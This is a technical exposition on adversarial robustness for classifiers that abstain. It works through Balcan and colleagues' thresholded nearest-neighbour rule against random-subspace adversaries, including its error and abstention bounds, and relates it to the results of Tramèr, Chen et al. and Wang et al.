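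Abstention can reduce the robust error from at least 1/2 to almost zero against the random-subspace adversary, even though it gains at most a factor of two in distance in Tramèr's setting, because the search in step 2 doesn't work against this adversary. The search requires a limited set of points from which the attacked input may have come. In Tramèr's setting, this set is the ball of radius ε/2 around z. The random-subspace adversary can move an input any distance, so no such ball exists, and the classifier isn't given the subspace S.

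Whether a classifier can recover the label of a moved point can depend on whether it knows S, as the example from the previous section shows. The training cats are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the training dog is at (10, 0), and a new cat is at (3, 0). The detector rejects every point more than 2.5 away from all the training points. The adversary moves the new cat along (0.6, 0.8) to (9, 8), and the detector rejects it. A classifier that knew the direction could search back along the line. The line passes within 1.6 of a training cat but no closer than 5.6 to the dog, so the classifier would find only the label "cat". A classifier that doesn't know the direction has to search along every line through (9, 8). One of these lines passes through the dog and another through a cat, so the classifier can't determine the label this way.

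Knowing S would thus make the reduction work even against unlimited movement. Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, write U(x) for the set of points to which an adversary can move x, and U⁻¹(U)(x) for the set of natural inputs that the adversary could move to some point in U(x). If U(x) is a ball of radius γ, U⁻¹(U)(x) is a ball of radius 2γ, which is where the factor of two comes from. If U(x) is F(x) + S for a known S, U⁻¹(U)(x) is no larger than U(x). But if S could be any subspace, both sets are the whole feature space, and no useful detector is robust over the whole space.

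An abstaining rule can be safe in the random-subspace model even if it answers wrongly at some points, as long as those points are so rare that a random subspace seldom reaches them. For example, when the input is a cat, the rule may give a wrong answer at points next to a training example of a dog. Tramèr's definition allows no such points within ε of the input. The two results are therefore compatible, but his reduction applies to any claim that the same rule stops every pixel change up to a given size. Such a claim would imply that a robust classifier exists for changes up to half that size, and it deserves the same suspicion as the claims made for the 12 detectors.

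### When refusals count as errors

Tramèr and Balcan's group both let a classifier reject attacked inputs without penalty. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may have to step in. They use CCAT, a method that rejects inputs on which the network has low confidence, to show how the usual measures miss this problem. On handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of the unaltered test images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But for 99.3% of the images, it rejected at least one version changed by 0.02 or less per pixel.

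Chen and colleagues count a rejection as an error if the input was changed by no more than αε, where ε is the attacker's limit and α lies between 0 and 1. They start from any two-class classifier that always answers and make it reject inputs near its boundary. With the best width for the rejected strip, the error against attacks of size ε is no higher than the original classifier's error against attacks of size (1 + α)ε/2. If rejecting an altered input never counts as an error (α = 0), this effective attack size is ε/2, which is Tramèr's factor of two. At α = 0.5 it is 0.75ε, and at α = 1 it is ε, so rejection gains nothing. They prove that the underlying bound is tight in the worst case.

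The effect is more drastic in the random-subspace model. The volume proof doesn't depend on what the other labels mean, so "don't know" can be one of them. If refusing an attacked input counts as an error, every bound in this section also applies to abstaining classifiers. A rule that answers only within a fixed distance of its training data does especially badly. Every line eventually leaves the region where it answers, so the adversary can force a refusal on every input. The changes that cause these refusals are assumed to be invisible, and Chen and colleagues penalize rejection most heavily when the change is small.

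## The nearest-neighbour rule and its error bound

Balcan and colleagues defend against the random-subspace adversary with a nearest-neighbour rule that classifies an input only if its distance to the nearest training point is within the threshold τ. The designer first removes any training points that lie closer to another class than the removal distance σ.

### The algorithm

The designer carries out steps 1 and 2 once, and the classifier repeats steps 3 to 5 for every input.

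1. Compute the feature vectors of the m training examples with the trained network F.
2. For each training point, find the distance to the closest training point with a different label. If this distance is less than σ, delete the point. The comparison uses the full training set, so a close pair loses both of its members.
3. Take the feature vector to be classified, which the adversary may have moved, and find the closest remaining training point.
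4. If that point is less than τ away, output its label.
5. Otherwise output "don't know".

With σ = 0 the rule keeps all its training points, and as τ grows without limit it turns into the plain nearest-neighbour rule.

The earlier example had training cats at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and a training dog at (10, 0). Suppose the training set also includes a cat picture at (1.5, 0) mislabelled "dog", and that τ = 2.5 and σ = 1. The mislabelled picture is 0.5 from the cat at (1, 0), so step 2 deletes both. The cat at (0, 0) is 1.5 from the mislabelled picture and stays. A new cat at (2, 0) is 2 from the closest remaining point, so the rule labels it "cat". A new cat at (3, 0) is 3 away, so the rule abstains. Without step 2, the mislabelled picture would be the closest training point to both new cats, and the rule would label them "dog".

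The defence relies on this rule being wrong only in a limited region. If the true label is "cat", the rule is wrong only within τ of a training point with some other label. All its mistakes therefore lie inside at most m balls of radius τ, however far the adversary can move the input.

### Why abstaining near the boundary fails

A seemingly simpler alternative is a linear classifier that abstains close to its boundary, where its predictions are least certain. It outputs one label if its score w · z − b is above a margin a, outputs the other if the score is below −a, and abstains in between. This is a sensible way to handle ordinary ambiguous inputs.

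Abstaining near the boundary gives no protection against the random-subspace adversary. Almost every line still crosses the boundary, and moving far enough along it in either direction takes the score past any margin. Balcan and colleagues point out that sufficiently large movements always defeat this kind of abstention. In the earlier example of two clusters r apart in 512 dimensions, with a flat boundary midway between them, suppose the classifier abstains on everything within r of the boundary. The median distance the adversary must move to get a wrong answer rises from about 17r to about 50r, but the classifier also abstains on every natural input, because the clusters are only r/2 from the boundary.

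Abstaining when the network's confidence is low has the same flaw. Networks usually compute confidence from the gaps between the class scores. With a linear last layer, those gaps eventually grow in proportion to how far the adversary moves the input in feature space, so the confidence approaches 100%.

A linear classifier assigns the label "dog" to an infinite region that contains one end of almost every line. The thresholded rule assigns it only inside a few small balls, which a random line in a high-dimensional space almost always misses.

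### The bound for one random direction

Let r be the distance from F(x) to the closest training point with a different label, and suppose τ is less than r. If the adversary can move F(x) along one random line (n3 = 1), the robust error on x is at most

m(τ/r)^(n2 − 1).

The proof measures the share of directions that lead to a wrong answer.

1. To win, the adversary has to come within τ of a training point with a wrong label. Let P be such a point, at distance D from F(x). D is at least r.
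2. A line through F(x) comes within τ of P only if its direction lies inside a cone around the direction of P. The half-angle θ of the cone satisfies sin θ = τ/D.
3. Draw the sphere of radius D around F(x). The cone cuts a cap out of it, and the rim of the cap has radius D sin θ, which is τ. The cap is flatter than a half-sphere of radius τ on the same rim and fits inside it, so the cap has at most half the area of a sphere of radius τ.
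4. The adversary can move forward or backward, so the opposite cap counts too. Together the two caps have at most the area of one sphere of radius τ. In n2 dimensions the area of a sphere is proportional to its radius to the power n2 − 1, so the share of successful directions is at most (τ/D)^(n2 − 1), which is at most (τ/r)^(n2 − 1).
5. There are at most m training points with a wrong label. The chance that the adversary can reach at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances.

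Balcan and colleagues compare the areas of the two spheres directly, and steps 3 and 4 add the reason the comparison is valid. Step 5 is a union bound, which requires no assumption about how the training points lie relative to each other or about the distribution of the data.

For CIFAR-10, which has m = 50,000 training pictures, with τ/r = 0.9 and n2 = 512, the bound is 50,000 × 0.9^511, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. With ten dimensions instead of 512, the bound is about 19,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The table shows how the bound depends on τ/r for 50,000 training points.

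| τ/r | Bound with 512 dimensions | Dimensions needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 24 |
| 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 148 |
| 0.95 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 302 |
| 0.99 | above 1 | 1,536 |

So τ does not have to be much smaller than r, as long as there are hundreds of dimensions. The size of the training set hardly matters. At τ/r = 0.9, a training set ten times larger needs only about 22 more dimensions for the same guarantee. The factor m overstates the adversary's chance when a network packs each class tightly, because the cones around neighbouring dogs then overlap and the chance is closer to that for a single dog.

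The bound applies to one input at a time, and r differs between inputs. If a cat's features lie closer than τ to those of a dog in the training set, the bound gives no guarantee for that cat. The robust error over a test set therefore depends mostly on how many inputs have a small r.

### Larger subspaces

For an adversary with n3 random directions, Balcan and colleagues prove that the robust error on x is at most

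m(cτ / (r√(1 − n3/n2)))^(n2 − n3) + m·c0^(n2 − n3),

where c is a positive constant and c0 is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that τ is small compared with r√(1 − n3/n2).

The proof uses what is called a peeling argument, which builds the subspace one direction at a time. Suppose the adversary already has i directions. It can close any gap between F(x) and a wrong training point P along those directions, so only the part of the gap perpendicular to them remains. If P is at distance r from F(x), this remainder is the projection of the gap onto a random subspace of dimension n2 − i, and its length is usually close to r√((n2 − i)/n2). The next direction is a random line within this smaller space, so the single-direction bound applies again, with fewer dimensions and a shorter distance. Adding these bounds over all n3 steps gives the first term of the theorem. The second term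 accounts for the chance that a projection is unusually short.

Each extra direction thus helps the adversary by shortening the distance left to cover and by lowering the exponent that makes the error small.

The theorem leaves c and c0 unspecified, so it can't be used as stated to compute a certificate for a particular network. The constants implied by the proof give only a weak certificate. The proof uses the random projection theorem, under which the squared length of a unit vector's projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space differs from k/d by a fraction δ or more with probability at most e^(−k(δ² − δ³)/4). This bound is smallest at δ = 2/3, where it equals e^(−k/27), which makes c0 about 0.964. With 50,000 training points, the second term alone is then above 1% unless n2 − n3 is at least 417, so in 512 dimensions the error bound could cover at most 95 directions,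 even for a tiny τ.

### The exact probability for one training point

The chance that the adversary can reach a single training point has an exact formula, so these constants are unnecessary. Let P be a training point at distance r from F(x), with all distances scaled so that r = 1.

Only the position of P relative to the subspace S matters. Instead of a fixed P and a random S, we can therefore take S as the space of the first n3 coordinates and P as a random point z on the unit sphere around F(x). The point of S closest to P shares its first n3 coordinates and has zeros in the rest. The squared distance from P to S is then the sum of the squares of the last n2 − n3 coordinates of z. For a random point on a sphere, this sum follows a beta distribution with parameters (n2 − n3)/2 and n3/2. The adversary can come within τ of P if the sum is at most (τ/r)², which has probability

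I_x(a, b), with x = (τ/r)², a = (n2 − n3)/2 and b = n3/2.

I_x(a, b) is the regularised incomplete beta function, the integral of t^(a−1)(1 − t)^(b−1) from 0 to x divided by the same integral from 0 to 1. Standard statistics software computes it. For a random plane (n3 = 2) it simplifies to (τ/r)^(n2 − 2).

The average squared distance from P to S is 1 − n3/n2 in these units. As long as (τ/r)² is well below this average, the adversary almost never gets close enough. When the two are equal it succeeds about half the time, which happens at

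n3/n2 = 1 − (τ/r)².

For τ/r = 0.5 and 512 dimensions, this is n3 = 384. The table shows how abruptly the protection disappears. The last column is the exact probability multiplied by 50,000, which is again a union bound.

| n3 | Chance of reaching one training point | Bound for 50,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ |
| 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁶³ | 9 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 256 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
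| 300 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.03% |
| 320 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% |
| 340 | 0.1% | above 1 |
| 360 | 4.7% | above 1 |
| 384 | 51% | above 1 |

With a single dog in the training set, a cat is fairly safe from an adversary that can move it in up to about 350 directions. With 50,000 training points of other classes, the guarantee stops holding soon after 320 directions. The adversary actually starts to succeed somewhere between these two numbers, at a point that depends on how spread out the training points are.

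With a larger threshold, the collapse occurs when the adversary has far fewer directions. At τ/r = 0.9, where the single-direction bound was still 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, an adversary with 97 of the 512 directions reaches a given training point about half the time. A designer who expects the adversary to have many directions therefore needs τ to be well below r√(1 − n3/n2). Testing the rule against one direction does not reveal the problem.

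Balcan and colleagues use the same rotation of P and S to prove a sharper version of their general theorem. It bounds the robust error by a constant times

(m/(n2 − n3)) · (τ/r)^(n2 − n3) · 1/B(n3/2, (n2 − n3)/2),

where B is the beta function, the integral from 0 to 1 in the exact formula. One way to get this from the exact formula is to replace the factor (1 − t)^(b−1) by 1, which can only raise the integral when n3 is at least 2. The constant is then 2. They present the result as an improvement for a fixed n3 and a growing n2, and there it is a real one, since the unknown c no longer multiplies τ/r and the term with c0 is gone.

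When n3 is a large share of n2, the simplified bound is much looser than the exact one. At τ/r = 0.5 and n3 = 256, the simplified formula gives 2.5% for one training point, while the true chance is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. For 50,000 training points, the simplified bound is far above 1. For a particular network, it is better to compute the exact beta function and multiply by m.

### Very large training sets

All these bounds grow in proportion to m, the number of training points, so they fail if m is exponential in n2 − n3. The rule itself can also fail with that many points. If the sphere of radius r around a cat's features holds so many training points labelled dog that balls of radius τ around them cover it, every ray from the cat's features hits one of the balls, and the adversary always wins.

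By the cap argument, this takes at least 2(r/τ)^(n2 − 1) dogs. For τ/r = 0.9 in 512 dimensions, that is about 5 × 10²³, far more than any data set contains. In ten dimensions the minimum is only six, so 50,000 training points could easily be enough.

Balcan and colleagues suggest using a random subsample of the training set in such a case. With τ/r = 0.5 and 15 dimensions, the bound is about 3 for 50,000 training points and 0.6% for 100. Subsampling raises the natural abstention rate, because fewer inputs then have a training point within τ. It also can't always make the bound small. With τ/r = 0.9 and ten dimensions, the bound is 39% even for a single training point.

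It is odd for a classifier to get worse with more data, and Balcan and colleagues take this as a sign that nearest neighbours is not the best method for such huge samples. They suggest instead estimating how dense each class is in each part of the space, so that one stray dog example would no longer be enough to make the classifier label an input "dog".

### Deleting points near another class

The bounds so far are good only if r is large, and a single mislabelled or unusual training picture can make r small for many inputs. Networks trained for long enough often gather each class around a single point of feature space (neural collapse), which makes r large for nearly all inputs. For noisier data, Balcan and colleagues use the removal distance σ to create the separation artificially.

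After deletion, any two training points of different classes are at least σ apart. But r is measured from a test point, and deletion applies only to training points, so the theorem also needs a condition on the data.

- Balls of radius τ/2, N of them in total, cover everything that remains of the classes after deletion. Each ball belongs to one class.
- Balls of different classes are at least σ apart at their closest points.
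- A natural test input falls into a ball of its own class with probability at least 1 − γ.

If τ is also small compared with σ, the robust error is at most a constant times

N(cτ / ((σ + τ/2)√(1 − n3/n2)))^(n2 − n3) + N·c0^(n2 − n3) + γ.

The proof replaces the training points by the centres of the balls. Suppose a test cat lies in a cat ball. Every dog ball is at least σ away from it, so the centre of a dog ball is at least σ + τ/2 away. To get the label "dog", the adversary has to move the cat to within τ of a training dog. That dog is at most τ/2 from the centre of its ball, so the moved cat must be within 3τ/2 of that centre. The earlier argument then applies with N centres in place of m training points, a radius of 3τ/2 in place of τ, and a distance of σ + τ/2 in place of r.

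For a single direction, the cone argument gives an explicit version:

N(3τ / (2σ + τ))^(n2 − 1) + γ.

With σ = 2τ, N = 100 and 512 dimensions, the first term is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹², so the guarantee depends almost entirely on γ, the share of natural inputs whose features fall outside the balls of their own class. An example is a cat that the network places among the dogs. The theorem counts all such inputs as errors.

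When σ = τ, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Balcan and colleagues set σ to at most τ in their main experiments, so this theorem does not explain the low errors they measured there.

Deletion can also discard many correctly labelled points because of one wrong label. If one point mislabelled "dog" lies among a hundred cats, all within σ of it, deletion removes that point and all the cats. If no other cats are within τ, the rule then abstains in a region where nearly all the training points were labelled "cat".

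### Directions that are not uniformly random

A real attack will favour some directions over others. Balcan and colleagues allow for this by capping the density of S's distribution at κ. If we measure density relative to a uniform draw, κ is 1 for the uniform distribution, and κ = 10 means that no small set of subspaces is more than ten times as likely as under a uniform draw.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the robust error against such an adversary is O(κ) times the bound for the uniform case. If the set of subspaces that come within τ of a given training point has probability p under a uniform draw, it has probability at most κp under the new distribution. A union bound over the training points completes the proof. They show that the set has a well-defined volume by arguing that it is convex, though it only needs to be closed.

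The result is less generous than it sounds because κ grows extremely fast in many dimensions. The table assumes that the adversary's line is random within a given angle of a fixed axis. It gives κ in 512 dimensions and the resulting bound for 50,000 training points and τ/r = 0.9.

| Greatest angle to the axis | κ | Bound on the robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (uniform) | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 80° | 13,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
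| 70° | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.01% |
| 60° | 10³³ | above 1 |

In three dimensions, a cone that reaches 60° from its axis contains half of all lines. In 512 dimensions, it contains only about one line in 10³³, because almost every line is nearly perpendicular to the axis.

The bound correctly gives no guarantee at 60°. At τ/r = 0.9, the successful directions around a training dog at distance r form a cone with a half-angle of 64°. If the adversary's narrower cone points at that dog, every line in it leads to the label "dog". If it points at an empty region, the adversary may never succeed. The theorem gives the same bound in both cases because κ measures only how concentrated the directions are, not where they point.

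The theorem gives no guarantee if the attack directions always lie in one fixed lower-dimensional part of the feature space, for example the same 100 of the 512 dimensions. That part has zero volume, so the density has no upper limit, even if the directions are perfectly random within it. This matters because a trained network may well move features along a limited set of directions.

### Earlier guarantees for nearest neighbours

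Earlier theory on nearest neighbours studied the opposite kind of adversary, who can move an input in any direction but only a limited distance. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri analysed this adversary for two classes and classifiers that never abstain. They define the robustness radius of an input as the shortest distance it must move to change the classifier's label. They call a classifier astute on an example if it labels the example correctly and the robustness radius there is large enough.

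Wang and colleagues find that the plain nearest-neighbour rule is not robust wherever the labels are noisy. If a random 5% of all labels are wrong, then as the training set grows, every input gets closer to a training point with a wrong label, so its robustness radius shrinks to zero. The rule's measured accuracy is still about 90%, because a test input and its closest training point have different labels only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. Voting among any fixed number k of neighbours doesn't stop the radius from shrinking to zero. If k grows fast enough with the training set, robustness approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which uses the true label probabilities, but Wang and colleagues consider the required k too large for practical use.

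Like deletion by σ, their alternative removes training points until opposite labels are far apart, then runs the plain rule with one neighbour. It differs in how it chooses which points to remove. It first marks the points whose label agrees with a clear majority of the points around them, provided that everything close by has the same label. It then keeps the largest well-separated set that contains all the marked points. In the example of one mislabelled "dog" among a hundred cats, this kind of procedure is meant to keep the cats and drop the dog, whereas deletion by σ removes them all.

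Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting classifier is robust in dense regions where one label is clearly more likely. They tested it on synthetic data, handwritten ones and sevens, and predicting the age of abalones. It did about as well as or better than both the standard rule and a version with adversarial examples added to the training set.

Later work by Yang and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri generalised the idea under the name adversarial pruning. As Balcan and colleagues describe it, the method preprocesses the data until the classes are well separated and then applies nearest neighbours. The same work defines the most robust classifier possible for a given distribution and shows that pruning approximates it from a finite sample.

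The guarantee of Wang and colleagues requires large samples, because the classifier has to learn which label is more likely in each region. The random-subspace bound of Balcan and colleagues instead holds for a training set of any size, but it gets weaker as m grows. This bound assumes separation. It also requires abstention, because without a threshold the plain rule answers everywhere and the impossibility theorem applies to it.

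The thresholded rule also gives some protection against an adversary who chooses the direction. Suppose a cat's features are a distance s from the closest training cat and r from the closest training dog. The plain rule is right as long as the adversary moves the features by less than (r − s)/2, because the closest training cat is then still closer than any training dog. The thresholded rule can be wrong only if the adversary moves the features to within τ of a training dog, which takes a move of at least r − τ. With s = 1, τ = 2 and r = 10, the safe distance rises from 4.5 to 8. If s and τ are tiny, it rises from about r/2 to about r, the same factor of two that Tramèr found for abstention against bounded attacks.

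## How often the rule abstains

A rule that always abstains has no robust error, so the error bound from the previous section means little without a limit on the natural abstention rate. The error bound can't provide this limit, because it improves as τ shrinks, even though the rule abstains on every input at τ = 0.

The natural abstention rate depends on where natural inputs fall in feature space, so limiting it requires assumptions about the data. Balcan and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough: the data form a limited number of tight clusters, or they have low intrinsic dimension, even if the feature space has many dimensions. Both cases also require the m training points to be independent draws from the same distribution as the test inputs.

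### Clustered data

Suppose that N balls of radius τ/2 contain all but a share δ of the natural inputs, and that each ball contains at least a share β of them. The balls may overlap. Balcan and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.3, or Theorem 6 in some copies) that if

m ≥ (1/β) ln(N/γ),

then with probability at least 1 − γ over the draw of the training set, the rule abstains on at most a share δ of natural inputs. The proof has four steps.

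1. Two points in the same ball are at most τ apart. Once a ball contains a training point, the rule therefore answers everywhere in it (ignoring distances of exactly τ).
2. A random training point misses a given ball with probability at most 1 − β. All m points miss it with probability at most (1 − β)^m, which is at most e^(−βm).
3. The chance that at least one of the N balls stays empty is at most N times this, or Ne^(−βm).
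4. This is at most γ when m is at least (1/β) ln(N/γ).

With ten balls that each hold 10% of the data and γ = 0.01, the formula gives 10 × ln 1000, or 69.1, so 70 training points are enough. Keeping (1 − β)^m instead of the exponential in step 2 would lower this to 66. Filling all ten balls takes 29 draws on average, and the rest are needed to reach 99% confidence. Balcan and colleagues note that for N separate, equally likely balls, a number of samples proportional to N log N is necessary as well as sufficient, just as it is for collecting a full set of cards from random packets.

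The dimension of the feature space does not appear in the formula, but rare kinds of input can greatly increase the number of training points required. Suppose nine balls share 99.9% of the data equally and a tenth ball holds the remaining 0.1%. Covering all ten means β = 0.001, which requires 6,908 training points. If the designer accepts abstention on inputs in the tenth ball, δ is 0.001 and 62 training points are enough.

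The formula also does not use labels. If a ball contains as many dogs as cats, the rule answers there and is often wrong, but under the theorem this still counts as a success. Only the error bound accounts for wrong answers, through the separation r.

The pictures that trained the network don't meet the requirement of independent draws, because training has already arranged their features. Balcan and colleagues point out that adding these pictures to the rule's training points can only reduce abstention, but each one also increases m in the error bound. If a designer has no other pictures, the theorem doesn't limit the abstention rate.

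The theorem also assumes that the designer deletes no training points (σ = 0). If σ is larger than τ, a ball with a single wrong label loses all its training points. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, a ball with 100 training points has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong label. With 500 points the chance is over 99%, so collecting more data can make the rule abstain more often.

### Data with few dimensions

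Natural data may not form clusters. For example, pictures of a cat slowly turning its head trace a curve in feature space, and a curve is one-dimensional even if the space has 512 dimensions.

The doubling dimension is a way to measure this. A distribution has doubling dimension d if doubling the radius of a ball around any natural data point, whatever the radius, multiplies the probability inside it by at most 2^d. For data spread evenly along a straight segment, d is 1, because a ball of twice the radius contains at most twice as much of the segment. For data spread evenly over a flat square, d is 2, even if the feature space has many more dimensions.

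*Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors* uses the more common definition, which is based on how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover any ball, regardless of how much data each contains. Suppose all cats lie at one point and all dogs at another. Two small balls cover everything, so the dimension is 1 under this definition. But if only one picture in 1,000 is a dog, expanding a ball around the dogs just enough to include the cats increases its share of the data from 0.1% to 100%, so d is about 10 under Balcan and colleagues' definition. They need this stricter definition because a random training set has to contain the rare class too.

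Let D be the diameter of the data, the largest distance between the feature vectors of two natural inputs. Balcan and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.4, or Theorem 8 in some copies) that if

m ≥ (2D/τ)^d · (d ln(4D/τ) + ln(1/γ)),

then with probability at least 1 − γ every natural input has a training point within τ. The proof shows that such data meet the covering condition, with δ = 0.

1. A ball of radius D around any data point contains all the data. Each halving of the radius keeps at least a share 1/2^d, so a ball of radius τ/2 contains at least (τ/2D)^d of the data. This is β.
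2. Place balls of radius τ/2 one at a time, each centred on a data point outside all the earlier balls, until they cover everything. The centres are at least τ/2 apart, so balls of radius τ/4 around them do not overlap.
3. Each of these smaller balls contains at least (τ/4D)^d of the data, so there can be at most (4D/τ)^d of them. This is N.
4. Putting β and N into (1/β) ln(N/γ) gives the formula.

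The table uses γ = 0.01. Its last column gives the smallest threshold at which the formula guarantees full coverage with 50,000 training points, the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

| Doubling dimension d | Training points needed if τ = D/10 | Smallest τ for 50,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 0.05% of D |
| 2 | 4,800 | 3.4% of D |
| 3 | 125,000 | 13% of D |
| 5 | 74 million | 40% of D |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 91% of D |

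Going from five dimensions to ten multiplies the required sample by almost six million. The proof actually requires larger samples than these figures, because repeated halving reaches the radius τ/2 exactly only if D/τ is a power of two. For τ = D/10 and d = 5, rounding the radii down to the next halving raises the requirement from 74 million to about 850 million.

For many distributions, the formula far overstates how much data is needed. If the data fill a five-dimensional cube evenly, 340 balls of radius D/10 have the same total volume as the cube, so by volume, covering it takes at least 340 training points. But this minimum also grows exponentially with dimension, to about 39,000 in ten dimensions and 380 million in twenty. A rule with 50,000 training points and τ = D/10 would abstain on at least 99.98% of the data in a twenty-dimensional cube.

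### One threshold for both demands

The threshold τ has to be large enough to cover natural inputs but small compared with r. With less data or more intrinsic dimensions, τ has to be larger, so the classes need to be further apart. According to the table, 50,000 training points guarantee coverage of ten-dimensional data only if τ is at least 91% of the diameter. The error bound would then require nearly every input to be further than that from the other classes.

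More training data allow a smaller τ, but they also increase the error bound, which is proportional to m. To see which effect is stronger, take an adversary with one random direction and put the required sample size into the bound m(τ/r)^(n2 − 1). Leaving out the logarithmic factor, the result is

(2D/τ)^d · (τ/r)^(n2 − 1) = (2D/r)^d · (τ/r)^(n2 − 1 − d).

Each intrinsic dimension of the data lowers the helpful exponent by one and multiplies the bound by 2D/r. For n3 directions the exponent becomes n2 − n3 − d and, apart from constants, r shrinks to r√(1 − n3/n2). Both guarantees can therefore hold together if d is far below n2 − n3. For one direction, the product is below 1 when

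d < (n2 − 1) · ln(r/τ) / ln(2D/τ).

With 512 features and D = 10τ, this allows up to 118 intrinsic dimensions if r = 2τ, and 17 if τ = 0.9r. Against a single random direction, these limits matter little in practice, because covering even 17-dimensional data at D = 10τ would take more than 10²² training pictures, far more than a designer would have.

This changes when the adversary can move inputs along many directions. With 300 of the 512 directions and τ = r/2, it can reach a given training point with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the union bound on the error stays below 1% for up to roughly two million training points. Three-dimensional data with D = 10τ need only 125,000 points, but five-dimensional data need 74 million, which raises the bound above one third.

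### Balls on the coordinate axes

Balcan and colleagues give an example that meets both requirements. In a feature space with n2 dimensions, they place a ball of radius τ/2 at distance 1 from the origin along each coordinate axis. Each ball belongs to one class, and a class may include several balls. The data are spread evenly over the balls, and τ is below 1/3.

The centres are √2 apart, so points in different balls are at least √2 − τ apart, which is more than 1. This makes r greater than 1 for every input. The covering condition holds with N = n2, β = 1/n2 and δ = 0, so n2 ln(n2/γ) training points are enough to fill every ball with probability 1 − γ. For one random direction, the robust error is then at most

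n2 ln(n2/γ) · τ^(n2 − 1).

The earlier case of ten balls and 70 training points has ten dimensions and γ = 0.01. With τ just under 1/3, the error bound is 70/3⁹, or about 0.4%, and the rule never abstains on a natural input. In 512 dimensions the rule needs 5,552 training points and the error bound is below 10⁻²⁴⁰. In three dimensions the rule needs 18, but the error bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

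In ten dimensions, 70 training points are enough for this example, but the doubling-dimension theorem would require more than 5 × 10¹¹. The balls are solid, so halving the radius around a ball's centre divides the probability by 2^n2, which makes the doubling dimension d at least n2. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the rule to abstain rarely. The rule can also abstain rarely on data of any dimension if they fit into a modest number of balls much smaller than the gaps between classes.

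### Refusals that the adversary can force

Both abstention theorems bound how often the rule abstains, but only on unattacked inputs. No similar bound is possible for attacked inputs, because the adversary can move any of them out of the region where the rule answers. The rule therefore guarantees that an attack will rarely produce a wrong answer, but an attack can still make it abstain instead of giving the right one.

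The adversary can make the rule abstain without moving the features far. Suppose it moves them a distance t > τ in a random direction. By the same cone argument as in the error bound, the new point is within τ of a given training point with probability at most ½(τ/t)^(n2 − 1). For t = 1.1τ, 512 dimensions and 50,000 training points, the chance that the rule still answers is below 10⁻¹⁶. The same argument therefore shows that high dimension makes wrong answers nearly impossible and abstention nearly certain.

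In the earlier example of two clusters r apart with a flat boundary midway between them, an adversary had to move a typical input 17r to change the linear classifier's label. With τ = r/2, a move of 0.55r forces the thresholded rule to abstain. Replacing the linear classifier with this rule prevents almost all wrong answers, but it also lets a much weaker adversary stop the system from answering.

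Chen and colleagues propose a measure that includes this harm. Their total robust loss is 1 if the adversary can cause a wrong answer. If the adversary can only cause refusals, the loss is the largest penalty for any refusal it can cause. In one version, the penalty falls linearly from 1 for refusing an unaltered input to 0 for refusing one altered by the full budget ε.

The thresholded rule scores very poorly on this measure if small input changes move the features far. In the earlier example with whole-number inputs, the budget was 1/4 and the random vector w had length 100. Changing the input (0, 3) by 0.00006 in the direction of w moves its features by 0.6, to about (0.36, 3.48). This is more than 0.5 from every point with whole-number coordinates, so a rule with τ = 0.5 abstains. The penalty for abstaining is 1 − 0.00006/0.25, or 0.9998, almost as large as the penalty for a wrong answer.

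Applications differ in how harmful a refusal is, so Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the error rate against α, where a refusal counts as an error if the adversary's change is at most a fraction α of its budget. They prove that the total robust loss is a weighted average of this curve whenever the penalty for a refusal falls from 1 to 0 as the change grows, without ever rising. For the thresholded rule in the random-subspace model, the curve can start near zero at α = 0 and jump to 100% once α is large enough for the adversary to move the features slightly more than τ.

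How much the abstention rate matters depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a website checks a million uploads a day and sends refusals to human reviewers. With a natural abstention rate of 1%, the reviewers get 10,000 cases a day. If an attacker controls 5% of the uploads and forces a refusal on each, they get 59,500. A site that hired enough reviewers for only the natural rate would be overwhelmed, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

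The fallback also has to be safe. If a mail filter delivers every message on which it abstains, a spammer can get messages through just by making it abstain. The robust error would be close to zero while all the spam arrived. If the filter instead holds those messages back, forcing it to abstain doesn't help the spammer, but someone who can tamper with other people's mail could use the same attack to block it.

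## Choosing the threshold from data

Balcan and colleagues prove that as the threshold τ rises, the robust error never falls and the natural abstention rate never rises. Raising τ makes the rule answer more often. Wherever it already answered, the closest training point stays the same, so the label does too. The adversary can therefore still reach any wrong answer it could reach before, and may be able to reach new ones. Natural inputs that already got an answer still get one. The argument assumes that the removal distance σ stays fixed, so it fails if the designer raises σ together with τ, as Balcan and colleagues do in some of their experiments.

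### A fixed abstention budget

The simplest way to choose τ is to decide how many natural inputs the rule may refuse. The designer takes some inputs that played no part in training, computes the distance from each to its closest training point, and sorts the distances. Suppose there are ten:

0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 2.0, 6.0

With a budget of 20%, the rule may abstain on the last two, so τ can be anything above 1.3 and up to 2.0. The designer should pick a value just above 1.3, because raising τ further can only increase the robust error. With a budget of zero, τ would have to be above 6.0, so a single odd picture would more than quadruple the threshold.

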